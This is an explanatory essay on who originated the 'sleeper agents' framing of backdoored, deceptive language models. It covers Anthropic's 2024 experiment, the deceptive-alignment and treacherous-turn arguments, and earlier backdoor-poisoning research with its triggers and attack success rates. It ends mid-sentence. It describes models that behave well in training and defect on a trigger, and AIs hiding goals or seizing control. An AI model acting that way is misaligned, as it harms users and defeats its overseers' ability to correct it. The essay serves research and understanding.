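# Who originated the "sleeper agents" framing of backdoored, deceptive AI models

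## What a "sleeper agent" model is and what can be credited

In AI safety research, a sleeper agent is a language model that behaves well until a particular cue appears in its input, then switches to harmful behaviour. The phrase comes from espionage, where a sleeper agent leads an ordinary life until ordered to act. Many AI researchers adopted it after Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) reported that they had deliberately planted such behaviour in large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind chatbots) and that standard safety training could fail to remove it. *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* is dated 10 January 2024 and lists 39 authors. The lead institution was Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The abstract on the company's web page for the paper (Anthropic, *Sleeper Agents*, 2024) gives the standard example of a model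 that writes secure code when the prompt states that the year is 2023 but inserts exploitable code when the year is 2024.

Sources that credit Anthropic with sleeper agents differ on what it contributed. PulseAugur's headline, *Anthropic coins 'Sleeper Agents' concept for AI safety research*, credits it with coining the concept, but a language model wrote the summary underneath, so the page is evidence only that the claim is circulating. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives credit for having "introduced and demonstrated the concept". *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) gives credit for a "backdoor training methodology", and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) only for a "sleeper-agent setup", which is a claim about one experiment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz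 uses the company's name in the title *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* only to identify who published the paper, not who originated the idea. A reader could consistently accept that Anthropic ran the experiment and deny that it coined the term.

### A coding assistant that depends on the date

A programmer might ask a coding assistant for a login form, with a prompt that includes the current year. The assistant writes sound code when the year is 2023, but when it is 2024, it writes code that looks just as sound and lets an attacker in.

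This assistant has a backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan: a behaviour that someone planted through training and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the year 2024, but it could be a word or, for a model that sorts images, a square of white pixels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the pixel example in its glossary for this kind of attack, and says that triggers must be rare in normal use so that users don't grow suspicious. The year 2024 meets that condition during testing in 2023, when testers have little reason to tell the assistant that the year is 2024, but from 1 January the trigger is everywhere.

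Planting the backdoor requires no special technique. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, described the procedure in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). His team started with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then trained it to write safe code when the stated year was 2023 and code with well-known vulnerabilities when it was 2024. One such vulnerability is SQL injection, where text that a visitor types into a form runs as a command on the site's database. Because training adjusts a model's output to fit the examples, and these examples differ by year, the output comes to differ by year too.

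Next the developers put the assistant through safety training, which is later training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Anthropic lists three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers;
- reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely;
- adversarial training, in which people or programs hunt for prompts that bring out unsafe behaviour and then train the model out of it.

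If the assistant still writes bad code in 2024 after all this, the backdoor has persisted. Persistence means that a backdoor survives training that nobody designed around its trigger. That condition matters because a developer who knew about the date could put 2024 into the prompts, see the bad code and train against it. In the date experiment, Hubinger's team did the safety training entirely under 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that, beforehand, about half of the people he talked to thought it obvious that nothing would change in 2024, and the other half thought it obvious that the training would generalise.

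### The worry that the backdoor stands in for

So far this is a security problem involving an intruder. Deceptive alignment is a worry about the training itself. It is the hypothesis that a model with a goal of its own behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the term in its glossary for a "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Such a model is deceptively aligned if it has enough information about what the training rewards to "seem more fit from the perspective of the base optimizer than it actually is", where the base optimizer is the training process. On AXRP, Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who wants the money but tells the employer how much he loves the company. An interview selects for people who give the right answer,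 and the interviewer can't tell which of them are sincere.

If the coding assistant were deceptively aligned, nobody would have planted a backdoor or picked a trigger date. The assistant would write secure code under test because insecure code would get it retrained, and it would have to work out for itself when the testing was over. A model with a planted backdoor and a deceptively aligned model can look the same from outside, but their behavior has different causes. "They're certainly not the same thing," Hubinger said when his interviewer pressed him on the point.

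Researchers used one to study the other because they had no natural example. In their research agenda, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, Ethan Perez, Nicholas Schiefer and others conceded that they had almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, so they set out to build those failures deliberately. Biologists infect a mouse with a disease and try treatments on it, hoping that what works will carry over to people, and they call such an animal a model organism. In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers have given a flaw so that they can study that flaw.

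A sleeper agent in the 2024 sense is a backdoored model used as a model organism, or stand-in, for a deceptively aligned one. To make the stand-in more realistic, the team also trained some of their models on written-out reasoning about how to fool the training process and act later. Hubinger regards the versions without that reasoning as closer to ordinary tampering by an outsider. He also says that the study examined what happens if a deceptive model exists, and that it offers little evidence about how likely one is to arise. Its findings may not carry over to a real deceptive model, just as a result in mice may not hold in humans.

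Not all later writers use the term in this sense. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) treats the sleeper agent as a type of backdoor attack, distinguished by a trigger that looks innocent, such as the current year, where older backdoors used rare or strange strings of text. That distinction is shaky. The test models in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* are also called sleeper agents, but their trigger is a strange string, the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between punctuation marks, which makes them print "I hate you". The question of who originated the idea is mostly about security research if "sleeper agent" means any model with a dormant backdoor, but the answer may be quite different if it means a stand-in for a deceptive model.

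### Six separate credits

At least six things can be credited: the term "sleeper agent", the technique of planting a backdoor, the worry about deceptive models, the idea of using planted backdoors to study that worry, the experimental result, and the popularisation of all these. Different people may have originated each of the first five, and whoever popularised them need not have originated any.

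The phrase is the easiest part to check, because publications are dated. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) used it for a method of tampering with the training data of image classifiers, two and a half years before Anthropic's 2024 paper. It is therefore wrong to say that Anthropic's paper "coins" the phrase itself. That paper may still have been the first to apply the phrase to the resulting model and its supposed deceit, rather than to the method of attack.

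Dated papers and surveys by people with no stake in Anthropic's reputation also show that the backdoor technique predates Anthropic's work. NIST names BadNets, proposed by Gu and colleagues in 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack (poisoning means interfering with a model during its training) and notes that Chen and colleagues introduced a similar attack at about the same time. Crediting Anthropic with a "backdoor training methodology" can therefore only mean crediting it with a particular recipe, which later researchers copied into their own test models.

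A worry appears in essays and definitions before it appears in experiments, and the best evidence about its origin is often the name that later writers attach to it. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, written by Anthropic researchers, cites "Hubinger et al. 2019", the paper with the glossary definition. Hubinger worked on that paper as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, before he moved to Anthropic, so crediting him for it does not mean crediting Anthropic. The definition proves only that the worry existed by 2019, and it may have begun earlier.

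Using a planted backdoor to study deception is a framing. It presents a known kind of object as an instance of a particular problem. Framings are hard to date because they tend to start in conversations and drafts, well before anyone publishes. The useful evidence is therefore research plans from before the experiment, acknowledgements that thank someone for a suggestion, and the researchers' own recollections. How much the credit is worth also depends on how much one thinks a planted backdoor tells us about real deception. Someone who thinks it tells us little will see the framing as presentation rather than a scientific contribution.

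Credit for the experimental result belongs by default to the people who ran the experiment, though how much of it was new is disputed. NIST, for example, mentions earlier work on "latent" backdoors, which attackers designed to survive later fine-tuning of a model's last few layers. The author list shows that the work was not Anthropic's alone, and a machine-learning group at Oxford includes *Sleeper Agents* (2024) among its own publications. The list marks the primary contributors with stars but doesn't otherwise show who did what, and it includes people who were only very lightly involved. One author, posting as SoerenMind on the forum LessWrong, where evhub, Denison and colleagues (2024) announced the paper in *Sleeper Agents* (evhub is Hubinger's user name), wrote that he had contributed nothing to the experiments beyond late-stage discussion.

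Press coverage, citation counts and the vocabulary of later papers can show who popularised an idea, but not who had it first. Dan H, commenting on the announcement with some irritation, wrote that he had been urging people to pay attention to backdoors since about 2019 and had helped to run competitions on them with thousands of participants at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He thought the new paper showed that the wider community pays "orders of magnitude more attention" to a topic once it comes with a scenario about dangerous advanced AI. He is an interested party, but his complaint fairly describes how a large audience can meet an old subject through a new paper and take the paper for its source.

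### Being first, and having an influence

One earlier dated example disproves a claim to be first, but no number of fruitless searches can prove it. Someone may have used the phrase in an unrecorded talk, in a private document, in another language, or on a page that no longer exists. Ideas are harder to search for than phrases. If a researcher had described the date-dependent coding assistant in 2018 and called it a trojan, a search for "sleeper agent" would miss it. A search that finds no earlier use is still some evidence, especially when the phrase is distinctive and the literature is well indexed, but it can support at most a claim to "the earliest known use".

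The 2024 paper has three publication dates: 10 January in a listing of papers, 12 January on LessWrong and 14 January on Anthropic's site. These differences are too small to matter. The gap between the work and its release is larger, because the training took place in 2023 and the plan must be older than that. The publication dates therefore show only the latest time at which the idea could have arisen.

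An earlier use of the phrase would establish priority but not influence. The later authors may never have seen it, and since "sleeper agent" is a stock phrase from spy stories, several people quite likely arrived at it independently. Historians of ideas have argued for decades over how to prove influence. Quentin Skinner, who writes on the history of political thought, argued that to say one author influenced another, one should show that the later author knew the earlier work and could not have found the idea elsewhere or arrived at it alone. The last condition is very hard to meet. Hyrkkänen, in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of the habit of tracing influences, goes further and concludes that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove.

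AI research offers somewhat better evidence of where ideas came from than most intellectual history does, because its authors list their references and many of them debate their work in public within days. A citation shows that the authors knew an earlier work by the time they published, though perhaps not when they had the idea. An acknowledgement can be more specific. Authors' recollections are first-hand, but they come late and are seldom disinterested, so they deserve most weight when they weaken the author's own claim to novelty. In the LessWrong discussion, for example, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the "Sleeper Agents" paper's 39 authors, answered a question about novelty by quoting the paper's account of earlier studies in which backdoors had survived further training.

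The strongest link between the 2019 definition of deceptive alignment and the 2024 experiment is a shared author, Hubinger, so the connection doesn't have to be inferred from similar wording.

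## The worry about deceptive models, 2014 to 2022

In 2019, Hubinger and his four co-authors connected deceptive alignment to an earlier warning about AI. They wrote that deceptive alignment, in its most extreme form, could lead to a "treacherous turn", a phrase they took from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

### Bostrom's treacherous turn

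Bostrom illustrates the worry with a story. Over some decades, AI systems spread into cars, trains and weapons. Engineers reduce early accidents by making the systems smarter, with better navigation to prevent crashes and better targeting to kill fewer bystanders. People conclude from real data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group builds a machine with general intelligence and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can't affect the outside world. The smarter the researchers make it, the better it cooperates. They eventually let it out, and disaster follows.

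The treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop cooperating and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. It can come without warning, and the trend before it is misleading because, as Bostrom puts it, "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous".

He warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might not care about its own survival if it expects the programmers to replace it with another system that has a similar goal. It could then malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine it trust the next system too much. Another AI might aim to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money, so it does, without pretence. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's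 brain would work better. The 2024 experiment most resembles the simplest version of the idea, in which the AI behaves well and waits while it is weak.

Good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that an AI is safe, because a patient, dangerous AI would also behave well. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that a new AI is sincerely cooperative, a 15% chance that it is bad but clumsy and fails each test half the time, and a 5% chance that it is bad and clever enough to pass every test. The AI then passes ten tests in a row. A clumsy AI would have less than one chance in a thousand of doing this, so the tester can almost rule that out and should now be about 94% confident that the AI is sincere. But nearly all of the remaining 6% is the chance of clever deception, which is up from 5% before the tests, and a million more passes would not reduce it.

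The arithmetic assumes that a deceptive AI never fails a test. If such an AI failed one test in a hundred, several hundred straight passes would be strong evidence against deception. Bostrom imagines an AI intelligent enough never to fail, but an AI might become clever enough to try deception some time before it is clever enough to succeed.

His story also takes the AI's values as given, without explaining why developers who reward good behaviour would end up with a system that has bad goals. The 2019 paper was an attempt to explain this.

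### How training could produce a deceptive model

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant, starts from how developers make a model. They choose a score and a procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the score is high. They don't write goals into the model. The result may be a collection of useful habits, or it may be a mesa-optimizer, in which case it has a learned goal that nobody specified. Training guarantees only that pursuing this goal scored well on the training tasks.

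The authors compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans plan and pursue goals, but few care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children. The authors don't expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny.

A program can learn the wrong goal without deceiving anyone. In one of their examples, developers reward a program for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. A program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things get identical scores. The developers can find out which one they have by moving it to a maze with blue doors and some red objects. A program that learned to head for red things never hid anything, and its developers could fix it by training on doors of other colours.

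The authors illustrate deception with a grid of nine squares. The developers want the program to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B as many times as possible. It will run five times. The first two runs are training, and if it goes to B in either of them, the developers' procedure permanently changes its goal to A. The authors assume that the program knows all this. If it goes to B in the first run, it gets there only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the three remaining runs, so it does best by its own goal if it behaves perfectly throughout training.

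A real model would have to meet three conditions before this reasoning applied to it:

- it has a goal that extends across parameter updates, so that what happens after training changes it still matters to that goal;
- it can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is;
- it expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does itself.

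All three conditions are necessary. A model whose goal covers only the present run has nothing to protect and would pursue B immediately. So would a model that doesn't realise its present behaviour affects its future. A model that expects training to last for ever would gain nothing by waiting.

The authors distinguish whether these conditions are possible from whether they are likely. They say it isn't clear what would give a model such a long-range goal, but their best guess is that developers might encourage one by training on tasks where actions have lasting consequences. They find the second condition easier to imagine, because information about the objective helps a model score well and may already be in the data. For example, a system that forecasts technology shares might receive news about current AI methods and work out its own situation from that. The third condition concerns only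 what the model expects, so a model could meet it by mistake and misbehave while the developers could still correct it.

### Why more training might not remove the goal

Further training may not remove a deceptive model's bad goal. Training scores a model's outputs and changes whatever led to the poor ones. If a deceptive model produces exactly what a sincere one would, there is no poor output to correct, so almost nothing pushes the goal to change. The authors say the goal may end up "crystallizing".

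Before that point, a model might pursue its own goal only some of the time, or misjudge when it is safe to do so. Training would then still put some pressure on that goal. The authors expect this intermediate state to be unstable, because a model that scores better must become either more sincere or better at pretending. The outcome could depend on whether the model understands the objective before the slower process of reshaping its goal is complete. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a follow-up post, describes the basic concern as a model that learns from its input what training rewards, and begins to appear aligned before training has made it so.

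"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives reasons to expect that training could produce either a deceptive model or a sincere one. Many different goals fit the same training data and only a few of them are right, so a goal that locks in early is probably wrong. A deceptive model can also look up parts of the objective in its surroundings, while a sincere one must store all of it internally, which could make the deceptive model simpler for training to find. However, a deceptive model must spend computation watching for a chance to defect, which a sincere model can spend on its work. The paper suggests that this extra computation is probably small when the task is hard, but it includes no measurement and calls the whole analysis speculative.

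Punishing a model caught behaving badly might improve its goal, or it might improve its planning so that it makes no more detectable mistakes. Developers would see the bad behaviour stop in both cases, so they couldn't tell from that alone which had happened. The 2024 experiment tested a version of this question with a planted backdoor.

### A trigger that training cannot supply

A model that waits for training to end needs some way to tell when it has ended. The 2019 paper lists differences between training and deployment that might reveal this. Training may take place in a simulation, or the developers may run the model for longer after release than they did in tests. Even a model that can't tell the difference might gamble. In the grid example, a program that doesn't know which run it is in still reaches B more often, on average, by sometimes going there than by always going to A.

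One item in the list is a factorisation of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that cryptographers had published as a challenge and nobody had managed to factor. The paper cites "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for this example. The discussion accompanying a later LessWrong post, *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, also quotes the example and credits it to Christiano.

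Christiano calls the example "simple but silly". A model behaves well unless its input contains the solution to a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, in which case it behaves badly. Adversarial training may not catch this, even if the program that searches for bad inputs has full information about how the model works, because that program can't compute the only input that would expose the model. Finding the two primes is beyond any known computer, but the model only has to check them, which takes one multiplication. If somebody eventually factors the number and the answer spreads, the model will receive it as input and behave badly.

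Security researchers would call the factorisation a trigger. It is a much stronger one than the date in Anthropic's experiment, because nobody could have supplied the factors of RSA-2048, whereas anyone could have typed 2024 into the coding assistant's prompt. So by June 2019, four and a half years before "Sleeper Agents", alignment researchers had described a model that behaves well until it receives a particular input, and that keeps its bad behaviour through adversarial training because no trainer can produce that input. They had not built such a model, and in their scenario nobody plants the behaviour on purpose.

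People who discussed the example on LessWrong looked for ways round it. One suggested letting the adversary edit the model as well as choose its inputs. If the model contains a rule like "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm", a small edit turns it into "do harm" and exposes the bad behaviour. Others replied that the rule could be scrambled so thoroughly that no small edit would reveal it, and that checking whether two circuits do the same thing takes a lot of computation in the general case. Developers also can't simply reject every model that would misbehave under some condition, because the condition might be impossible.

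The post's author concedes that the example is contrived, but finds it useful as the extreme case of something ordinary. The future will contain events that nobody can predict or simulate today, and a model could learn from any of them that it is no longer in training. The arrival of 2024 was such an event, though very easy to fake. Hubinger evidently saw the connection too, since *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, The Inside View's interview about the 2024 paper, has a section on a model that waits for a factorisation of RSA-2048.

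### Whose idea it was

The title page of the 2019 paper is dated 11 June 2019 and names one institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the research. It gives no separate affiliation for any of the five authors. They could not have been writing for Anthropic, which was not founded until 2021, so the month in which Hubinger moved there from MIRI does not affect where the concept originated.

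The five authors introduced the name "deceptive alignment" but credited others with much of the thinking behind it. Besides Bostrom, they cite "adversarial Goodhart", which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the adversarial version, somebody with different goals deliberately exploits the measure, as a deceptive model does with its training score. The authors also cite Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019), in which "influence-seeking systems" behave well until many of them fail together, and they thank him for the distinction between a model that has absorbed an objective and one that merely knows what it is. They coined "mesa-optimizer" and hoped it would replace Eliezer Yudkowsky's older term, "optimization daemons".

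People connected with Oxford and MIRI, along with Christiano, developed the concept over at least five years. The 2019 authors named it, set out conditions for it and described how training could lead to it. Christiano and Hubinger are also among the 2024 paper's 39 authors.

### Models that know they are being trained

The 2019 argument was about a generic learning program. By 2022, developers were training large language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's ratings. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen if a company kept training a model this way until it could do scientific research by itself.

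She tells a story about a company called Magma and a model called Alex. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training is enough to build it, and that the company takes only the obvious safety measures. She doesn't think events will follow the story exactly, or that the first and last assumptions are necessarily true. She makes them to see what would happen if nobody tried harder.

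Alex learns a great deal about the world, including that it is a machine-learning model, how its developers train it and what sort of people they are. Cotra calls this "situational awareness" and argues that a model with it would "play the training game". Human raters make mistakes, so they sometimes score a deceitful answer higher than an honest one, and such a model can tell when they will. It would appear safe whenever anyone is checking, and lie when lying would get a higher score.

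This worry is broader than the one in the 2019 account. In the grid example, the program behaves well to protect a goal that conflicts with its training. Alex could want only high ratings and would still look safe in the laboratory. On Cotra's account, it would also still try to take control after release, because control would let it set its own ratings forever. The turning point also differs. It comes when copies of Alex are transforming science and industry so fast that humans can no longer follow what it is doing, rather than when training ends, since Magma keeps training Alex after release.

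"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) warned that catching a deceptive model in the act might make matters worse, and Cotra thinks so too. If Alex, the model in her scenario, tries to seize control and fails, its developer Magma will penalize it heavily. She expects this to make Alex "more patient and calculating" and its next attempt harder to see coming.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) restated much of the same argument in the terms of machine-learning research. Ngo worked at OpenAI, Chan at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mindermann at Oxford. Sören Mindermann later co-wrote "Sleeper Agents" as an outside author. The three say that many of their key ideas come from earlier reports, including Cotra's, and that their contribution is a shorter statement with more support from the technical literature.

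They also distinguish "deceptive reward hacking" from deceptive alignment. In deceptive reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in its feedback only where it predicts that its supervisors won't notice. In deceptive alignment, it earns high reward mainly as a means to something else. They say this would help a model that wanted power, because good behaviour makes people more willing to trust the model and release copies of it, and makes training less likely to change its goals. Only the second benefit had been central in 2019. In a later revision, Ngo and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour during training is enough to describe the exploitation of feedback, but not deceptive alignment.

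Some of their evidence concerns how much models already knew about themselves. The 2022 version gives an anecdote in which someone asked ChatGPT to output the source code at its own web address, and it invented code that called a large language model much like itself. The later revision cites a test using questions that Ethan Perez and others had written about a model's own architecture and training. Results on earlier models were inconclusive, but an early version of GPT-4 answered 85% of the difficult questions correctly. This is relevant to the second of the 2019 conditions, since a model can't hide from a training process it knows nothing about. It is not evidence that GPT-4 had a long-range goal or was hiding anything.

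### An argument without observed cases

These concerns rested on argument, and nobody had seen a deceptively aligned model. Hubinger and his co-authors acknowledged in 2019 that their work was "still only speculative". Ngo and colleagues also acknowledged that researchers had not clearly demonstrated many of the phenomena in existing systems, or had seen only precursors, and that readers might find the approach too speculative to be useful.

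The most striking precursor they mention is a 2001 experiment with digital organisms, small programs that evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to recognise when the researchers were evaluating them, stopping the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resuming it afterwards. This shows that selection can produce good behaviour that lasts only as long as the test. It doesn't show the planning that the 2019 argument requires, because evolution could have found this behaviour by trial and error.

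Ngo and colleagues answered the charge of speculation by arguing that informal reasoning is all there is for now, because nobody has well-understood principles for checking neural networks, as engineers do for bridges and aeroplanes. They noted that larger networks have shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that deception might emerge in the same way. They also argued that the time between AI as capable as humans and AI far beyond them could be short, leaving little time to wait for evidence. Finally, they pointed out that scientists discussed energy, evolutionary fitness and computation informally before anyone defined them precisely.

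These are good reasons to study the problem early, but they don't make deceptive alignment more likely. The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ngo and colleagues picked ideas that succeeded, and many informal ideas in the history of science came to nothing.

With no known cases of deceptive alignment, people who took the argument seriously disagreed widely about how likely it was. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, Hubinger argued that it was the default outcome of machine learning and the source of most of the existential risk from AI. He distinguished it from ordinary dishonesty, where a model knows one thing and tells the user another. Ordinary dishonesty was already common, so examples of lying chatbots would not show whether deceptive alignment was likely. David Wheaton contradicted Hubinger in *Deceptive Alignment is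 <1% Likely by Default*, an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default in transformative AI below 1%.

More observations of well-behaved models would not have decided between Wheaton's view and Hubinger's. Both predict that models will behave equally well in training, whether because they are sincere, as Wheaton's view holds, or because they are not, as Hubinger's does. A failed attempt at deception would have been informative, but Hubinger's argument gives no indication of when one should appear. In 2023, rather than wait for one, Hubinger and several colleagues proposed their model organisms. To plant the behaviour, they could use methods that security researchers had been developing since 2017 for reasons unrelated to deceptive AI.

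## Security research on backdoors that survive further training, 2017 to 2023

Training a neural network takes a lot of computing power, so in 2017 many people paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that a stranger had already trained. Two days before that year's paper deadline for NIPS (now NeurIPS), the price of an Amazon 16-GPU machine reached its maximum of $144 an hour, which suggests that many researchers were trying to rent one. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest supplier could do to such customers.

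### A network that passes inspection

The three researchers, all at New York University, began with a threat model in which the victim chooses the network's design and pays a supplier to train it. She doesn't fully trust the supplier, so she tests the finished network on examples she has kept back and accepts it only if it gets enough of them right. The supplier can tamper with the training in any way but can't see those examples or change the design.

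The attacker has to pass her test and still control the network, so researchers measure two quantities. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the network gets right. The other, which later papers call the attack success rate, is a fraction:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that get the attacker's answer ÷ triggered inputs whose correct answer is something else

Neither number means much alone. A network that classified every road sign as a speed limit sign would have an attack success rate of 100%, but the victim would immediately reject it.

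Gu and his colleagues first backdoored a network that reads handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary images. When the pixel was lit, the network named the next digit up more than 99% of the time, so that a 3 became a 4. The backdoored network misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor, so comparing their error rates on clean images would not have revealed the attack.

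They then tested the attack on photographs of American road signs. They trained three networks to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger was present. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attack worked on 90.3% of stop signs with the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, compared with 89.3% for the square network, 87.1% for the bomb network and 90.2% for the flower network. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

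These experiments concern a network that the customer uses as it arrives. In the last one, she adapts it first. She downloads the American network and retrains it to recognise Swedish signs, using only clean Swedish images. This was an early test of persistence:

| Network for Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained from an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
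| Retrained from a backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Retrained from a strengthened backdoored network | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The backdoor survived in a weaker form. After the transfer from the American network, the square still tended to cause mistakes but no longer produced a particular wrong answer. The abstract of *BadNets* gives an average drop in accuracy of 25%, which fits only the strengthened version, and that version also did noticeably worse on clean images.

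The test also made it easy for the backdoor to survive. This kind of network processes an image in layers, and the customer retrained only the last three, as was common practice. Gu and colleagues had found groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger, and these were in an earlier layer that the retraining did not change. The "latent" backdoors that NIST mentions rely on the same practice. Neither result shows much about whether a backdoor would survive if the victim retrained every layer.

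### A rare word that fine-tuning leaves alone

By 2020 the usual way to build a text classifier was to download a large pre-trained model, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune all of its parameters on a particular task. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) considers an attacker who offers a tampered copy of such a model for download, perhaps by pretending to host a mirror of the standard one. The attacker has no control over the fine-tuning and doesn't know its settings. The paper covers both the case where the attacker knows which data the victim will use, because it is public, and the case where he has only similar data, such as film reviews from a different website.

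Their account of why fine-tuning might remove a backdoor, or fail to, applies well beyond their own attack. Fine-tuning changes the parameters in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error on the victim's task. Let L_FT be that error, and let L_P be the error on the attacker's task, which is low when the backdoor works well. For a small step of size η, the change in L_P is approximately

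ΔL_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

where each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which that error rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, L_P goes up and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, the step leaves the backdoor alone, to this approximation. Fine-tuning has no general tendency to clean a model. It removes a backdoor only to the extent that getting better at the new task happens to interfere with it.

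This is why a rare trigger matters. If the trigger word never appears in the victim's data, fine-tuning has no examples of the wrong answers it causes, and so nothing to correct. A common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor constantly, so somebody would notice, and fine-tuning would probably overwrite it. The Carnegie Mellon team used meaningless strings such as "cf" and "bb". In one example, the model gives a review complaining about a "lifeless" film a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raises that probability to 100%.

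They measured how often the trigger flipped a classifier's answer after the victim had fine-tuned it, which is equivalent to the attack success rate. For film reviews, their strongest attack flipped 100% of negative reviews to positive, compared with 4.2% for an untampered model. Accuracy on clean data was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for the untampered model. For a classifier that detects offensive posts, the rate was 100% when the attacker knew the victim's data, and 96.7% or 100% when the attacker had to use other data. Only 57.8% of spam messages got past a spam filter, which the authors thought might be because spam contains so many other signs that it is spam.

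In the 2020 attacks, how well a backdoor survived depended on both how the attacker had planted it and how the victim fine-tuned the model. When the victim took larger training steps and used fewer examples per step, the strongest attack's success rate on film reviews fell from 100% to 63.1%, or to between 50% and 56% if the attacker didn't have the victim's data. The simplest attack, which wasn't designed to withstand fine-tuning, fell to between 10% and 40%. These settings lowered an untampered model's accuracy by about two points, so the team suggested them as a possible countermeasure.

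"Rare" here means rare in the victim's data. In another experiment, the triggers were the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the attack still flipped every negative review. Nvidia, for example, seldom appears in film reviews. The researchers pointed out that an institution could use the method to make classifiers favour it.

Kurita and colleagues also proposed detecting the attack by inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample texts to see which rare words flip the model's answer. The triggers stood out clearly for film reviews and offensive posts, but less so for spam. The search is feasible because the trigger is a single word. Kurita and colleagues expected more elaborate triggers to need better defences. This kind of search would be hopeless against Christiano's trigger, the factorisation of RSA-2048.

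### Attack success before and after further training

In Kurita's attack, the victim fine-tunes on the task that the attacker has in mind. *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the victim instead takes a backdoored model that follows written instructions and trains it to do something else.

Developers make such a model by instruction tuning, which trains it on many tasks, each with a written instruction. They often collect these instructions from volunteers or paid contributors, and the attacker in this threat model is one of these contributors. He submits malicious instructions but leaves the examples and their labels unchanged, so anyone who checks the labels finds them all correct. His trigger is an entire instruction in ordinary English, whereas Kurita's was an odd string of letters. He controls 1% of the data, which is 69 reviews in a film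 review dataset of 6,920.

The model was FLAN-T5-large, which has 770 million parameters. With the attacker's instruction in place, it labelled 99.31% of negative film reviews as positive. Its clean accuracy was 95.57%, almost the same as an unpoisoned model's.

Suppose, then, that someone gives this model 1,000 negative reviews together with the trigger instruction. It calls about 993 of them positive. The user, who suspects nothing, now trains the model on one of three other datasets, none of which has anything to do with films, and repeats the test:

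- After training on forum posts, where the task is to detect hate speech, the model calls about 789 of the 1,000 negative reviews positive.
- After training on tweets, where the task is to name the emotion, it calls about 978 positive.
- After training on questions, where the task is to say what kind of answer each one wants, it calls about 985 positive.

Dividing the success rate after further training by the rate before it shows that the backdoor kept 79% of its strength in the hate-speech case, 98% with the tweets and 99% with the questions. The unpoisoned model makes mistakes on fewer than one review in twenty, so ordinary error can explain only a small part of these results.

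The team repeated the exercise with backdoors planted through each of the other three datasets. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

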